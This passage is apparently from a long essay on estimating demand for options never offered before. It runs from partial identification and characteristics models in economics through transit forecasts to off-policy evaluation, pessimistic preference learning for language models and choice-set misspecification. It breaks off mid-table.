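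Maximisation by itself does not tie the value of one good to purchases of others, and this is also true of goods never sold. Varian called this dependence on seeing the whole choice set a "sad fact". The remedy, a limit on past spending, works less well for goods never sold. It was informative about coffee, but everyone already knows that past spending on the boat was zero. The useful limit would be on what people would spend if the boat ran, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

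### New menus made of familiar options

Analysts can often infer something about what people would choose from a menu nobody has faced, as long as the options on it are familiar. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, set out a general method that treats a population as a mix of types, each with its own complete ranking of the options. The shares of people who made each choice in the past rule out some mixes. For each remaining mix, the analyst works out what people would choose from the new menu, then reports the range of answers.

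Suppose an employer offers staff either a bus pass or a parking space one year, and 60% take the bus pass. In another year the choice is between a bus pass and a bicycle, and 70% take the bus pass. If the staff's tastes haven't changed and the employer now offers all three, at most 60% will take the bus pass, because the other 40% still prefer parking to the bus pass. The share could be as low as 30% if the 40% who prefer parking and the 30% who prefer cycling are entirely different people. The past choices can't narrow the range beyond 30% to 60% without a further assumption.

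Now suppose the employer is considering a tram pass, in a town that has never had a tram. No earlier menu included one, so any mix of rankings that fits the past choices will still fit them wherever the pass is added. All the staff would choose the pass if it were at the top of every ranking, and none would if it were at the bottom. The predicted share could therefore range from 0 to 100%, even if the analyst had seen the staff choose from every possible menu of the other three options.

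Past choices constrain the familiar options on the new menu. If the employer offers a bus pass, a parking space and a tram pass, the bus pass's share can't rise above 60%, because nobody who prefers parking to the bus will switch to the bus when the tram pass is added. Past choices don't show how many people would switch from the bus to the tram.

Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extended the method to goods that people buy in varying quantities, at combinations of prices that the analyst has not observed. Their bounds are the tightest possible without further information. *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (2019) gives a simple version for a good that people either buy or don't. Suppose the island boat has run at €30, and 40% of the people with €100 to spend bought a ticket. If the fare falls to €25, at least 40% of them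 should buy one, because anyone who would rather have the trip and €70 than keep €100 would also rather have the trip and €75. The lower bound on the share of buyers is the highest share seen in any past case where the ticket was no better a deal than it would be now. If the boat has never run, there are no past cases, and the lower bound is zero.

Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) proved in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that, with four or more options, even choices from every possible menu never determine the mix of rankings in a population. With seven options, there are 5,040 possible rankings, but a complete set of menus gives only 441 choice shares from which to work out how common each ranking is.

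Some useful quantities are easier to learn. Sher and colleagues show that the share of people who would be better off with one menu than with another depends only on what people choose when both menus are combined. In the tram example, the share of staff who would gain from adding the pass is the share who would choose it from the longer menu, which the employer can learn only by offering that menu.

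### What stronger assumptions add

In practice, analysts assume more than that people choose consistently and prefer more to less. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, used a simulated population to measure how much each further assumption helps. These people would earn between $50,000 and $400,000 a year for full-time work, and can work full time, three-quarter time, half time or not at all. They currently pay 20% tax on income up to $100,000 and 30% above that. The task is to predict tax revenue per person if the government switches to a flat 25% rate.

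| What the analyst knows or assumes | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Also current working hours, and that people like both income and leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Also that tastes have the same mix at every wage up to $200,000, and the same mix at every wage above it | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Also that everyone's utility function has the CES form | $6,883 to $10,444 |

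The true figure in the simulation was $9,211. CES (constant elasticity of substitution) is a family of formulas in which a single number, the elasticity, determines how readily someone trades income for leisure.

Observing people's hours and assuming that they like income and leisure hardly narrowed the range. Nearly all the narrowing came from assuming that people at different wages are alike and that their utility functions have a particular shape, called CES. The CES assumption was true here because Manski built the simulated people that way. An analyst of real taxpayers cannot be sure that it holds, and Manski complains that researchers regularly adopt such strong assumptions for convenience.

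Choice data can sometimes expose a false assumption. When Manski also assumed that everyone within each of the two wage groups had the same elasticity, no mix of tastes fitted the better-paid group's behaviour, so the data refuted the assumption. But when a good is missing, the data can't expose the false assumptions that matter most. An analyst who assumes that c is 2 for everyone in the seaside town is wrong about both Ben and Carla, and no receipt for cheese or chocolate could reveal the mistake.

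The tax problem is also a relatively easy case, because a flat tax would offer people mostly new combinations of two familiar things, income and free time. The same kinds of assumption are less useful for estimating the value of a good that nobody has had.

Monotonicity is the assumption that more is better. For the boat trip, it sets the bottom of the range by ruling out negative values of c, but it does not lower the top. It helps more when a new option is at least as good as an old one in every respect. If a second boat made the same crossing in half the time for the same fare, nobody who cared only about time and money would stay with the first. But new options are seldom better in every respect. Sher and colleagues proved that monotonicity does not make the mix of rankings identifiable when there are more than three options and none of them beats another on every feature. Four ferry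 tickets, each for a faster and more expensive crossing than the last, meet these conditions.

Separability is the assumption that the new good does not affect how someone ranks bundles of the old ones. It would fail if, for example, people wanted more chocolate on days when they took the boat. Varian (1988) pointed out that separability restores the constraints on visible purchases that a hidden good removes. *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (Varian, 1983) showed that economists can also test for separability when they have data on all the goods concerned. The assumption is less useful for a missing good, because every function of the form u(x) + cz is separable, so assuming separability does not exclude any value of c. It does let the analyst predict, before the boat arrives, that Carla will split the money she has left after buying her ticket into €35 for cheese and €35 for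 chocolate. But because z was zero in every past purchase, those purchases cannot show whether the assumption is true of the boat.

Assuming that people are similar can narrow the range much further if somebody has already had the option. Suppose another town along the coast has a boat, and 40% of its residents buy a €30 ticket in a typical month. If the two towns have the same mix of tastes and incomes and face the same other prices, the forecast for the first town is 40%. If the analyst assumes only that the two shares differ by no more than 15 percentage points, the forecast is 25% to 55%. Both forecasts are much narrower than 0 to 100%, but they rely on the other town's ticket sales, and with those in the data the boat is no longer unprecedented. If no town has ever had a boat, assuming that all towns are alike implies only that they share the same unknown demand.

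Similar purchase records are also weak evidence of similar tastes for something new. Ben and Carla have made all the same purchases, so a program that paired people by their shopping would treat each as a perfect guide to the other.

Getting a single number nonetheless requires some assumption of similarity. In *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, Chen (2025) examined what standard demand models assume about unobserved outcomes. If prices and product characteristics varied at random across many markets, an analyst could learn the average effect of changing them without further assumptions. Predicting what one particular market would do requires assuming that some effect is the same across markets, at least after a suitable mathematical transformation of the sales figures. Chen argues that every method of making such predictions needs an assumption of this kind. Forecasts for new products usually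 make it about features, assuming for instance that saving ten minutes is worth as much on a boat as it was on a bus.

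## Predicting demand for a new option from its features

Ben's and Carla's receipts were useless for predicting who would take the boat, because cheese and chocolate have almost nothing in common with a boat trip. A record of their bus journeys might have helped, since bus and boat trips both cost money and take time.

Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people value goods for their features, so an economist can value a new good as a new mix of old features. W. M. Gorman had reached the same idea ten years earlier in a paper on the egg market, which he did not publish until 1980. This idea is the main reply to the argument that past choices do not determine the value of an option that was never offered.

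Polisson (2011) compares the two theories in *Goods versus Characteristics*. In the usual one, a shopper has a utility function u(q) over quantities of goods, q. In the features version, the shopper has a utility function v(z) over quantities of features, z, and a table shows how much of each feature a unit of each good contains. A new good adds a row to the table but leaves v unchanged. An analyst who has learned v from past purchases can therefore measure the new good's features and calculate its utility before anyone has bought it.

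Polisson studied British households' purchases of whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk, and described each type by two features, fat and "milkiness". Suppose nobody sells semi-skimmed yet, whole milk has 40 grams of fat per litre and costs €1.20, and skimmed milk has none and costs €1.00. Mixing half a litre of each makes a litre with 20 grams of fat for €1.10. If shoppers care only about fat and milkiness, nobody will pay more than €1.10 for a litre of semi-skimmed, whatever their tastes for those two features. Without the features, the only ceiling would be the shopper's income.

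The features theory is stricter than the usual one, so purchases are more likely to contradict it. With only two features, for example, a household should rarely buy all three kinds of milk, because some pair will usually provide the same mix of features at least as cheaply. Polisson found that the features theory did better on average once he adjusted for its strictness. But its whole advantage came from reducing three goods to two dimensions, and other ways of simplifying might have done as well. The milk purchases are therefore weak evidence that fat and milkiness are what households care about.

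Semi-skimmed milk can be made by mixing whole and skimmed milk, but most new options are harder to value because they aren't mixtures of existing ones. A tram, for example, can't be made by combining a bus and a taxi, so the analyst has to estimate what each feature is worth.

### What past choices reveal about each feature

Suppose the value of a ride to a commuter, in euros, is a·speed + b·quiet, with speed in tens of kilometres an hour and quiet on a scale from 0 to 10. The city has a slow bus with a speed of 2 and a fast bus with a speed of 4, both with a quiet score of 3. From years of fare changes, the analyst knows that the commuter takes the fast bus whenever it costs at most €2 more than the slow one. The difference in value between the buses is (4a + 3b) − (2a + 3b), which is 2a, so a is €1.

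The b terms cancel, so the commuter would have made the same choices whether b was 0 or 50. The analyst can predict that a new bus with a speed of 3 and a quiet score of 3 will be worth €1 more than the slow bus. But a tram as fast as the fast bus, with a quiet score of 8, will be worth 5b more than that bus, and the analyst can't learn anything about b from the fares.

Now suppose the slow bus is old and has a quiet score of 2, and the fast bus is newer and has a score of 4. The commuter still pays up to €2 extra for the fast bus. Then 2a + 2b = 2, so a and b add up to €1, but the analyst can't tell how much of that is for speed and how much is for quiet. Whether the split matters depends on the new option.

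| Value compared with the fast bus | If a = 1, b = 0 | If a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | If a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express bus (speed 6, quiet 6) | €2 | €2 | €2 |
| Tram (speed 4, quiet 8) | €0 | €2 | €4 |
| Motorbike taxi (speed 6, quiet 2) | €2 | €0 | −€2 |

The forecast for the express bus is the same in every column because it continues the old pattern, in which faster vehicles are quieter. The tram and the motorbike taxi break that pattern. When utility is a weighted sum of features, past choices determine a new option's value only if the analyst can express the difference between it and some familiar option as a combination of feature differences that people have already weighed against money.

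In real data, speed and quiet are seldom perfectly correlated. If they nearly are, the analyst can estimate a and b separately, but the estimates will depend on the few vehicles that broke the pattern, and if the estimate of a is too high, the estimate of b will be too low. The forecast will still be good for the express bus and poor for the tram. Data on a few hundred commuters who could also choose a fast, noisy bus would help much more than data on another million using the same two buses.

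### BART and other new railways

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tested the approach on a railway that had not yet opened, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) around San Francisco. Planners then relied mainly on gravity models, which predict the flow of travellers between two zones from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) explains that planners found it very hard to get a useful answer about a new railway from these models. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973 and used a logit model to relate their choices to details such as waiting time and the distance to a bus stop. The team described BART in the same terms, made a forecast, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

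| Share of journeys to work | Actual, 1975 | McFadden's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Shared car | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden attributes this forecast to loose gravity-model calculations and some boosterism. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, and the actual number was 131,400.

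McFadden's forecast for BART was more accurate than his forecasts for the options people already had, which were 4.1 percentage points too low for driving alone and 2.7 points too high for buses. An error of 4 points on BART would have meant a forecast of about 2% or 10%, and the story would be much less famous. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running, and some of the errors presumably cancelled out.

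BART also suited the method. Bay Area commuters had long weighed fares against time spent riding, walking and waiting, so a train ride was largely a new combination of familiar features.

Forecasts for other railways have been much worse. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecasts with first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. More than nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high. Rail forecasts exceeded actual traffic by 106% on average, or by 65% including two unusual German projects. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic, which left the operator with platforms that were too long and trains it didn't need.

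The road forecasts were also inaccurate, with half of them off by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as they were too high, as we would expect from honest uncertainty. Because nearly all the rail errors were in the same direction, Flyvbjerg and colleagues look to forecasters' incentives for an explanation. They speculate that promoters of rail projects have learned that a high forecast helps to win approval and that they face little penalty for being wrong. Rail forecasts did not improve over the thirty years, although forecasting techniques supposedly did, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

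Selection might account for part of the pattern. Suppose forecasters are honest and err equally often in both directions, but governments build only the lines with high forecasts. The finished lines will then include more overestimates than underestimates. However, governments choose among road projects too, and the road forecasts were not inflated, so selection would have to be much stronger for railways. Slow growth in ridership might also matter, because the comparison uses each line's first year. BART carried about 313,000 one-way trips per weekday thirty years after opening, although by then it had more routes and the district had 34% more people.

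Whatever the cause, these planners usually overestimated demand for a line, even though they had no record of anyone using it. A group of Danish road forecasters underestimated demand instead. When traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, they adjusted their models as if the fall would last. Traffic grew again in the 1980s, so their forecasts were far too low, and the typical error rose from 3% to 55% in about ten years. Although roads were already familiar to drivers, the forecasters went wrong by assuming that people would respond to fuel prices and incomes as they had in a few unusual years. A forecast for a new option depends on the same kind of assumption.

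### The logit model's bonus for new options

Some high forecasts come from the logit model itself rather than from incentives. The model adds a random term to the utility of each option, drawn separately for each person, to represent everything the analyst has not measured. Each person then chooses the option with the highest total utility. A new option gives everyone one more draw. The best of three draws is higher on average than the best of two, so people in the model are better off even if the new option is a copy of an old one.

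The standard illustration is a city where half of the commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which commuters don't care about. Half of them should still drive, and the rest should split between the two buses. But a logit model that gave the car and the red bus equal utility must give the blue bus the same utility, so it predicts that a third of commuters will take each option. This means it wrongly predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus.

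In the model, the average value of a menu in euros is, apart from a constant, ln(Σ exp(uⱼ))/α, where uⱼ is the part of option j's utility that its features explain and α is the utility of one euro. Suppose u is 0 for both the car and the red bus, and α is 0.5. Adding a blue bus that differs from the red one only in its paint raises the value from ln(2)/0.5 to ln(3)/0.5, a gain of €0.81 per trip for the average commuter. Offering buses in a hundred colours would be worth €7.84 more than offering the red bus alone. Even a slower bus at the same fare, with a u of −1, would add €0.34.

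If the model predicts that a share s of people will take the new option, the average gain simplifies to −ln(1 − s)/α. When s is small, this is close to s/α, so each person who takes the new option gains about 1/α on average, or €2 in this example. At the same small predicted share, the gain per user is the same for an excellent new vehicle as for a repainted bus.

One way to reduce the bonus is to let the weights on features differ from person to person, which turns the model into a mixed logit. Commuters with a strong liking for buses in general then make up most of the blue bus's passengers. But each option still has its own random term, so some of the bonus remains. Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan, a family car that became popular in the United States in the 1980s, showed how large it can be. Petrin compared models with and without data on which sorts of households bought which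 cars. The models without these data gave much larger estimates of the minivan's value to consumers, mainly because they attributed too much of that value to the random term.

Steven Berry and Ariel Pakes dropped the separate random terms in their pure characteristics model of 2007. In that model, people differ in how much they care about each feature, and a product may also have some quality that the analyst can't measure. A blue bus that matches the red one in every respect gives each person the same utility as the red one, so it adds nothing. However, real choices rarely fit so strict a model. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, cites a study of computer purchases in which over half of the data contradicted every linear utility function, even though the researchers had measured 19 features. Forecasting is also difficult because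 nobody has yet bought the new product, so the analyst has to assume a value for its unmeasured quality.

Whether the bonus is a mistake depends on what the random term reflects. If it reflects real tastes, such as a fondness for blue, a new option does give some people something they wanted. If it reflects slips by the person choosing or poor measurement by the analyst, the gain is imaginary. Banzhaf shows that choice data can't separate these interpretations. In simulations, a mixed logit and a model with much smaller random terms both estimated well what each feature was worth, but they disagreed about the value of new products. When the simulated people had the large random tastes that a logit assumes, the logit was right and the other model's values were lower. When they cared almost entirely about features, the logit's values were too high. So even if a model explains existing choices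 well, an analyst may not know whether it exaggerates the value of a new option.

### Low estimates for school vouchers

A logit can also give values that look too low. Kamat and Norris (2020), in *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model*, studied a programme in Washington, DC, that gave low-income families a voucher of up to $7,500 towards the cost of a private school. There were more applicants than vouchers, so a lottery decided who got one. Of the students who won a voucher, 70% enrolled in a participating private school, compared with 8% of those who lost the lottery.

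The lottery reveals demand at only two sets of prices, with and without the voucher, which leaves the voucher's value uncertain. Suppose a single school charges $4,000. At that price 8% of families choose it, and 70% choose it when a voucher makes it free. If the additional 62% would have come for a discount of a few dollars, a place is worth almost $4,000 to each of them, and the average value of the voucher across all families is close to $2,800. If they would come only when the school was free, they gain nothing from the voucher, and the average is $320, all of it from families who would have paid the fee anyway.

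Kamat and Norris assumed that the voucher affected choices only by lowering prices at the 68 participating schools, and that a higher price at one school never reduced demand for another. With no further assumptions, the average value of a voucher was between $364 and $5,239. When they also assumed that demand was a fairly flexible smooth function of prices, the range narrowed to between $795 and $3,038. Several standard logit models, including mixed ones, all gave estimates towards the bottom of the wider range, and some estimates fell below the narrower ranges. Kamat and Norris suggest that the logits underestimated how strongly families respond to lower prices.

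The logit estimates may still be right, since they lie within the wider range. The study also concerns cheaper places at existing schools, so the bonus for new options does not apply. But it does show that we can't correct a logit forecast simply by lowering it. The assumed shape of demand can make the estimate too low while the random term makes it too high, and the analyst may not know which effect is larger.

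A range can be enough to settle a practical question. Even the lowest possible average value of a voucher, $364, was more than the government's net cost of about $150. The cost was that low because many families chose cheap private schools and most of their children would otherwise have been in government-funded ones.

### Pricing a new mix without a logit

Banzhaf applied similar reasoning to features. In 2009 and 2010, researchers surveyed residents of five states in the Southern Appalachians, where acid rain had damaged streams, forests and bird populations. Each of the 1,512 people in Banzhaf's sample answered six questions. Each question offered a choice between doing nothing and one or two versions of a clean-up programme that would raise respondents' state income tax for ten years. The versions differed in cost and in how much they would improve streams, forests and the numbers of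 three kinds of bird.

Suppose a programme improves only streams, and each improved stream is worth the same amount to a household. The household agrees to pay $30 a year for 10,000 improved streams but refuses to pay $100 a year for 20,000. A thousand improved streams must then be worth between $3 and $5 a year to it, so a programme that improves 15,000 is worth between $45 and $75 a year. With three features, each answer rules out some combinations of weights. A linear program, a standard method of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum within limits of this kind, then finds the highest and lowest value the new programme could have.

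Some households gave answers that no set of weights could explain. For these, Banzhaf adjusted the costs of the options by the smallest amounts that would make the answers consistent. In a version of the method that lets the value of an extra stream change as more streams improve, 88% of households needed no adjustment, and the average adjustment was less than a dollar. The equivalent random terms in a mixed logit averaged about $75.

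Banzhaf then valued a programme that would improve 15,000 streams and 250,000 acres of forest and raise the bird populations by 15 percentage points. The average household valued it at between $44 and $210 a year. The mixed logit estimate was $49, with a 95% confidence interval of $35 to $64. That interval accounts for sampling error but assumes the logit model is correct. The logit results alone would suggest that the programme was very unlikely to be worth $100 per household, but the answers are consistent with twice that.

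Even the wider range depends on an assumption about what counts as a feature. Some people may like or dislike the idea of a government programme regardless of what it achieves. When Banzhaf allowed for this, the range became −$282 to $223, which doesn't show whether the average household wants the programme. Better questions could narrow the range. In a simulation that used each answer to set the price in the next question, the range narrowed almost to a single value after 50 choices, but few people would complete a survey that long.

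Nobody in the survey had to pay the tax, so the answers may not match what people would really do. The survey also created the variation that the method needs. Healthier streams are not sold, so Banzhaf could not have learned from purchases what a stream was worth relative to a bird. The programme he valued combined features in amounts within the range the survey had covered.

### Where features fail

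Suppose the clean-up would also make mountain lakes clear enough to swim in, but none of the questions mentioned lakes. The weight on lakes would then be multiplied by zero in every inequality, so it could be zero or any positive number. Banzhaf recommends setting a maximum by hand when the data don't provide one, so the top of the range would be a number the analyst chose.

Bookings from 1990 also can't show how much weight travellers would put on weightlessness, because no travel agent sold a week in orbit that year. An analyst could redescribe weightlessness as a thrill, which people had already paid for in roller coasters and parachute jumps, but this wouldn't settle the weight. The week in orbit would become a new mix of familiar features, and the analyst would still have to decide how many parachute jumps a week of weightlessness is equal to. No booking from 1990 could show that the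 answer was wrong.

Features can also fail to predict demand when each of them is familiar. Before there were sleeper trains, travellers had paid for seats on day trains and for beds in hotels. A weighted sum would value a sleeper train as a seat plus a bed, and would leave out the day that travellers save by sleeping on the way, which neither provides alone. To include this benefit, the analyst needs a term that multiplies travel by sleep. That term was zero for every option in the old data because none offered both, so the analyst cannot estimate its weight from those data, just as with a new feature.

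Features are therefore enough to predict demand for a carton of semi-skimmed milk or an express bus that continues an old pattern, and they were nearly enough for BART. In such cases people have already weighed the relevant features against money, the amounts are not far outside their experience, and combining the features adds little to their separate effects. Tastes must also stay the same, as the Danish forecasters found.

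When an option does have a new feature, its familiar features may still set a minimum on its value. If nobody dislikes quiet, a quiet tram is worth at least as much as a noisy bus with the same speed and fare. An analyst whose data contain no variation in quiet will probably leave it out of the equation. This has the same effect as setting b to zero, so the forecast for the tram equals that minimum.

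## How missing evidence becomes a low estimate

The tram's forecast was low because of the equation the analyst chose, not because commuters had shown that quiet was worthless. A different equation would have given a different number.

The claim that learners undervalue options never offered before depends on default values like this one. Every learner lacks data on such an option and still has to act on some estimate of its value, which could be too high or too low. The estimate is low only if the default is low, so anyone who claims that learners undervalue these options has to show that the default is low.

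Missing evidence sometimes leads to a high estimate instead. The random term in a logit model gives every new option a bonus, and a recommender system on the Chinese shopping site Taobao overrated unfamiliar items.

### A default value of zero

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one article and wants to know how many clicks a different rule for choosing articles would bring, without trying it. Inverse propensity scoring estimates this from the log of past visits. It gives each visit a weight, which is the probability that the new rule would have shown that article divided by the probability that the old rule did. The estimate for a new rule π is

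R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ)

where xᵢ is what the site knew about visitor i, yᵢ is the article it showed, rᵢ is the reward (1 for a click and 0 otherwise) and π₀ is the old rule.

The site has three articles, and all its visitors have similar tastes. They would click on A 30% of the time they saw it, on B 50% and on C 80%. The old rule showed A on a random 75% of visits and B on the rest, so a log of 1,000 visits has 225 clicks from 750 showings of A and 125 clicks from 250 showings of B. To evaluate a rule that always shows B, the site gives each visit with B a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, and each visit with A a weight of 0. The estimated click rate is 4 × 125 / 1,000, or 0.5, which is correct. The same calculation gives 0.3 for always showing A.

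The old rule never showed article C, so a rule that always shows C would have shown a different article in every logged visit. Every visit therefore gets a weight of 0, and the estimate is 0 instead of 0.8, even with a million logged visits.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the size of this error. Their Proposition 1 is

bias of R̂(π) = −E[ Σ π(y|x) · δ(x, y) ]

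where the sum covers only the options y that the old rule never showed to visitors like x, and δ(x, y) is the average reward that option y would have earned. The estimate therefore leaves out exactly the reward that the new rule would get from options outside the log's support. A rule that shows B half the time and C half the time would really earn 0.65 per visit, but the estimate is 0.25, because the 0.4 from C is missing.

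The stronger claim seems to hold only because the site counts a click as 1 and a missed click as 0. Rewards on this scale can't be negative, so the error is never upward. The site could just as well count a click as 0 and a missed click as −1, which subtracts 1 from every reward without changing what visitors want.

| Article | True click rate | Estimate if a click counts 1 and a miss 0 | Estimate if a click counts 0 and a miss −1 |
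|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

C still scores 0, but it now ranks first instead of last. Its true value on the new scale is −0.2, so the method overestimates it by 0.2, as Proposition 1 predicts. C would rank first even if only 10% of visitors would click on it, so its rank is not evidence that it is good. Whether the site undervalues C depends on where someone put zero on the scale.

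Sachdeva and colleagues saw this in experiments. In one, a program had to choose the right category for each image in a standard collection. As the researchers removed more categories from its log, the rules it learned by inverse propensity scoring got worse. They became much worse when the rewards were moved from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, presumably because most of the missing categories were wrong but still counted as 0, which was now the best possible score. More data would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a bad rule is worth −0.7 on the lower scale and makes 60% of its choices from unlogged options that are all worth −1. The estimate omits their contribution of −0.6 and comes to −0.1, so the bad rule ties with a good rule that is really worth −0.1.

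A designer can instead choose the default openly. Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Assuming the lowest possible reward for every unlogged option gave worse results than predicting its reward from features. Banning unlogged options did even worse, probably because it often ruled out the best choice. But the predictions became much less accurate when the researchers hid some features, so they recommended limiting the share of choices that a new rule can give to unlogged options. That controls the risk, but the value of C remains unknown. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, note that logged data alone generally can't remove the bias, and propose trying the missing options.

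Assuming the lowest possible reward for a missing option can be reasonable if the option is missing for a reason. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that existing systems tend to avoid options that work badly. Suppose half of all possible articles are good, and editors reject 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. An article the editors rejected then has only an 18% chance of being good. But an article nobody thought of writing was never judged, so its chance is still 50%. An analyst who assumes 18% for that article too will underestimate it.

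### Deliberate pessimism

When the lowest possible reward is 0, as with clicks, inverse propensity scoring gives the same result as assuming the worst about every unlogged option. Many systems that learn from fixed data are designed to use estimates close to the worst case for such options, because they can't test an option before relying on it.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give the most popular answer to a common question, and has records of people comparing various answers with a standard one. One answer won 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Twenty others were compared only twice each, and each would win 30% of the time in the long run. There is an 85% chance that at least one of the twenty won both of its comparisons by luck. If that happened and the company picks the answer with the highest recorded win rate, it will choose a poor answer over a good one.

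A pessimistic learner scores each answer by the bottom of the plausible range for its win rate. With a one-sided 95% confidence bound, the answer with 600 wins scores about 57% and an answer with two wins out of two scores about 22%, so the company keeps the good answer. But if one of the twenty has a true win rate of 90%, it still scores 22% after two wins. It would need six wins in a row to overtake the leader, and a learner with fixed data can't arrange the other four comparisons. Even a very good answer scores 0 if nobody has compared it.

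Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model on human comparisons of answers. They usually fit a reward function to the comparisons and then adjust the model to produce answers that score highly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case with four options in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. The paper's pessimistic method scores each course of action by the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well. With high probability, its loss in the same case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

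When an option has a feature that never varied in the comparisons, its worst-case score depends on how large a weight the analyst was willing to consider for that feature, so the score is again a default the analyst chose.

The guarantee for a pessimistic learner also depends on what the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with a coefficient. For a single question with one best answer, the coefficient is 1 divided by that answer's share of the data. It is 10 if the best answer makes up 10% of the data and 100 if it makes up 1%, and the learner needs ten times as much data in the second case for the same guarantee. If the best answer never appears, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A pessimistic learner should therefore do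 nearly as well as the best well-covered alternative, which may be much worse than an answer that is missing from the data.

Pessimism seems to work for options with some coverage. Barla and colleagues trained several copies of a language model on separate parts of the comparisons and made an answer likely only if every copy favoured it. Their version of Meta's Llama won 76% of comparisons with the starting model, while two earlier pessimistic methods won 70% and 71%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method without this pessimism, improved the models during the first few passes through the data and then made them worse.

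Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied systems that generate many answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Generating more answers helps at first, but eventually the system finds bad answers that happen to score well. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When this prediction was poor, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and lowered its score.

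| Correct answers when choosing among 512 | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. In one example, a wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. The penalty probably responded to the answer's unusual format, since it could not check the arithmetic. These results are good evidence against trusting an unfamiliar answer's high score when a search has selected the answer for that score. They are weaker evidence about new goods, because the correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on what people like.

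The penalty comes from a method called curiosity, which measures unfamiliarity in much the same way but adds it to the score so that a learner seeks out new situations. Yu and colleagues subtracted it instead. An option that the data don't cover can therefore get a high or low score from the same measurement, depending on whether the system's designer wants it to explore or be cautious.

A learner that can try options will correct a default estimate that is too high, because it will try the option, collect data and lower the estimate. If the default is too low, the learner won't try the option and so won't get the data it needs to correct the mistake. Tran-The and colleagues use a high default for this reason, choosing whichever option has the highest plausible reward. A learner that must commit to one choice, such as a city deciding on a railway, can't rely on this correction and has more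 reason to be cautious.

Researchers who favour pessimism also worry about taking it too far. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for blocking answers that are slightly unfamiliar but better. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a language model to reply to online reviews, argues that DPO can be too conservative because it keeps the model close to past human replies, which may not be very good. It proposes a looser constraint based on support. In general, such a constraint lets a model favour a rare reply over a common one, as long as the data contain similar replies. This helps with good options that were rare in the data, but it still excludes any that never appeared.

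### Reading "not available" as "rejected"

A learner can also undervalue a missing option by wrongly counting it as one the person rejected. Ana's lunch counter never sold dumplings. Suppose she bought soup on Monday, and an analyst wrongly thinks dumplings were on the menu. In the analyst's logit model, soup has a utility of 0, the sandwich has −1, and dumplings are equally likely to have 2 or −2. With all three on the menu, Ana would buy soup with a probability of 11% if she loved dumplings and 67% if she disliked them. The analyst therefore lowers the probability that she loves dumplings from 50% to 15%. After five such lunches, it is about 1 in 6,700. With the correct menu, it would have stayed at 50%.

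Moving the zero on the scale would not fix this, because the logit depends only on differences in utility. More data makes the error worse, since every lunch without dumplings counts as another refusal.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mistake in robots that infer what people want from their behaviour. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

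They sorted such mistakes into five classes, according to how the robot's list of options differs from the person's real one and whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They then simulated a person who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. The person wanted to reach a goal quickly and avoid the lava, and the robot had to infer how much the person cared about each. Regret is how much worse the robot then did than one with the correct list.

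| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
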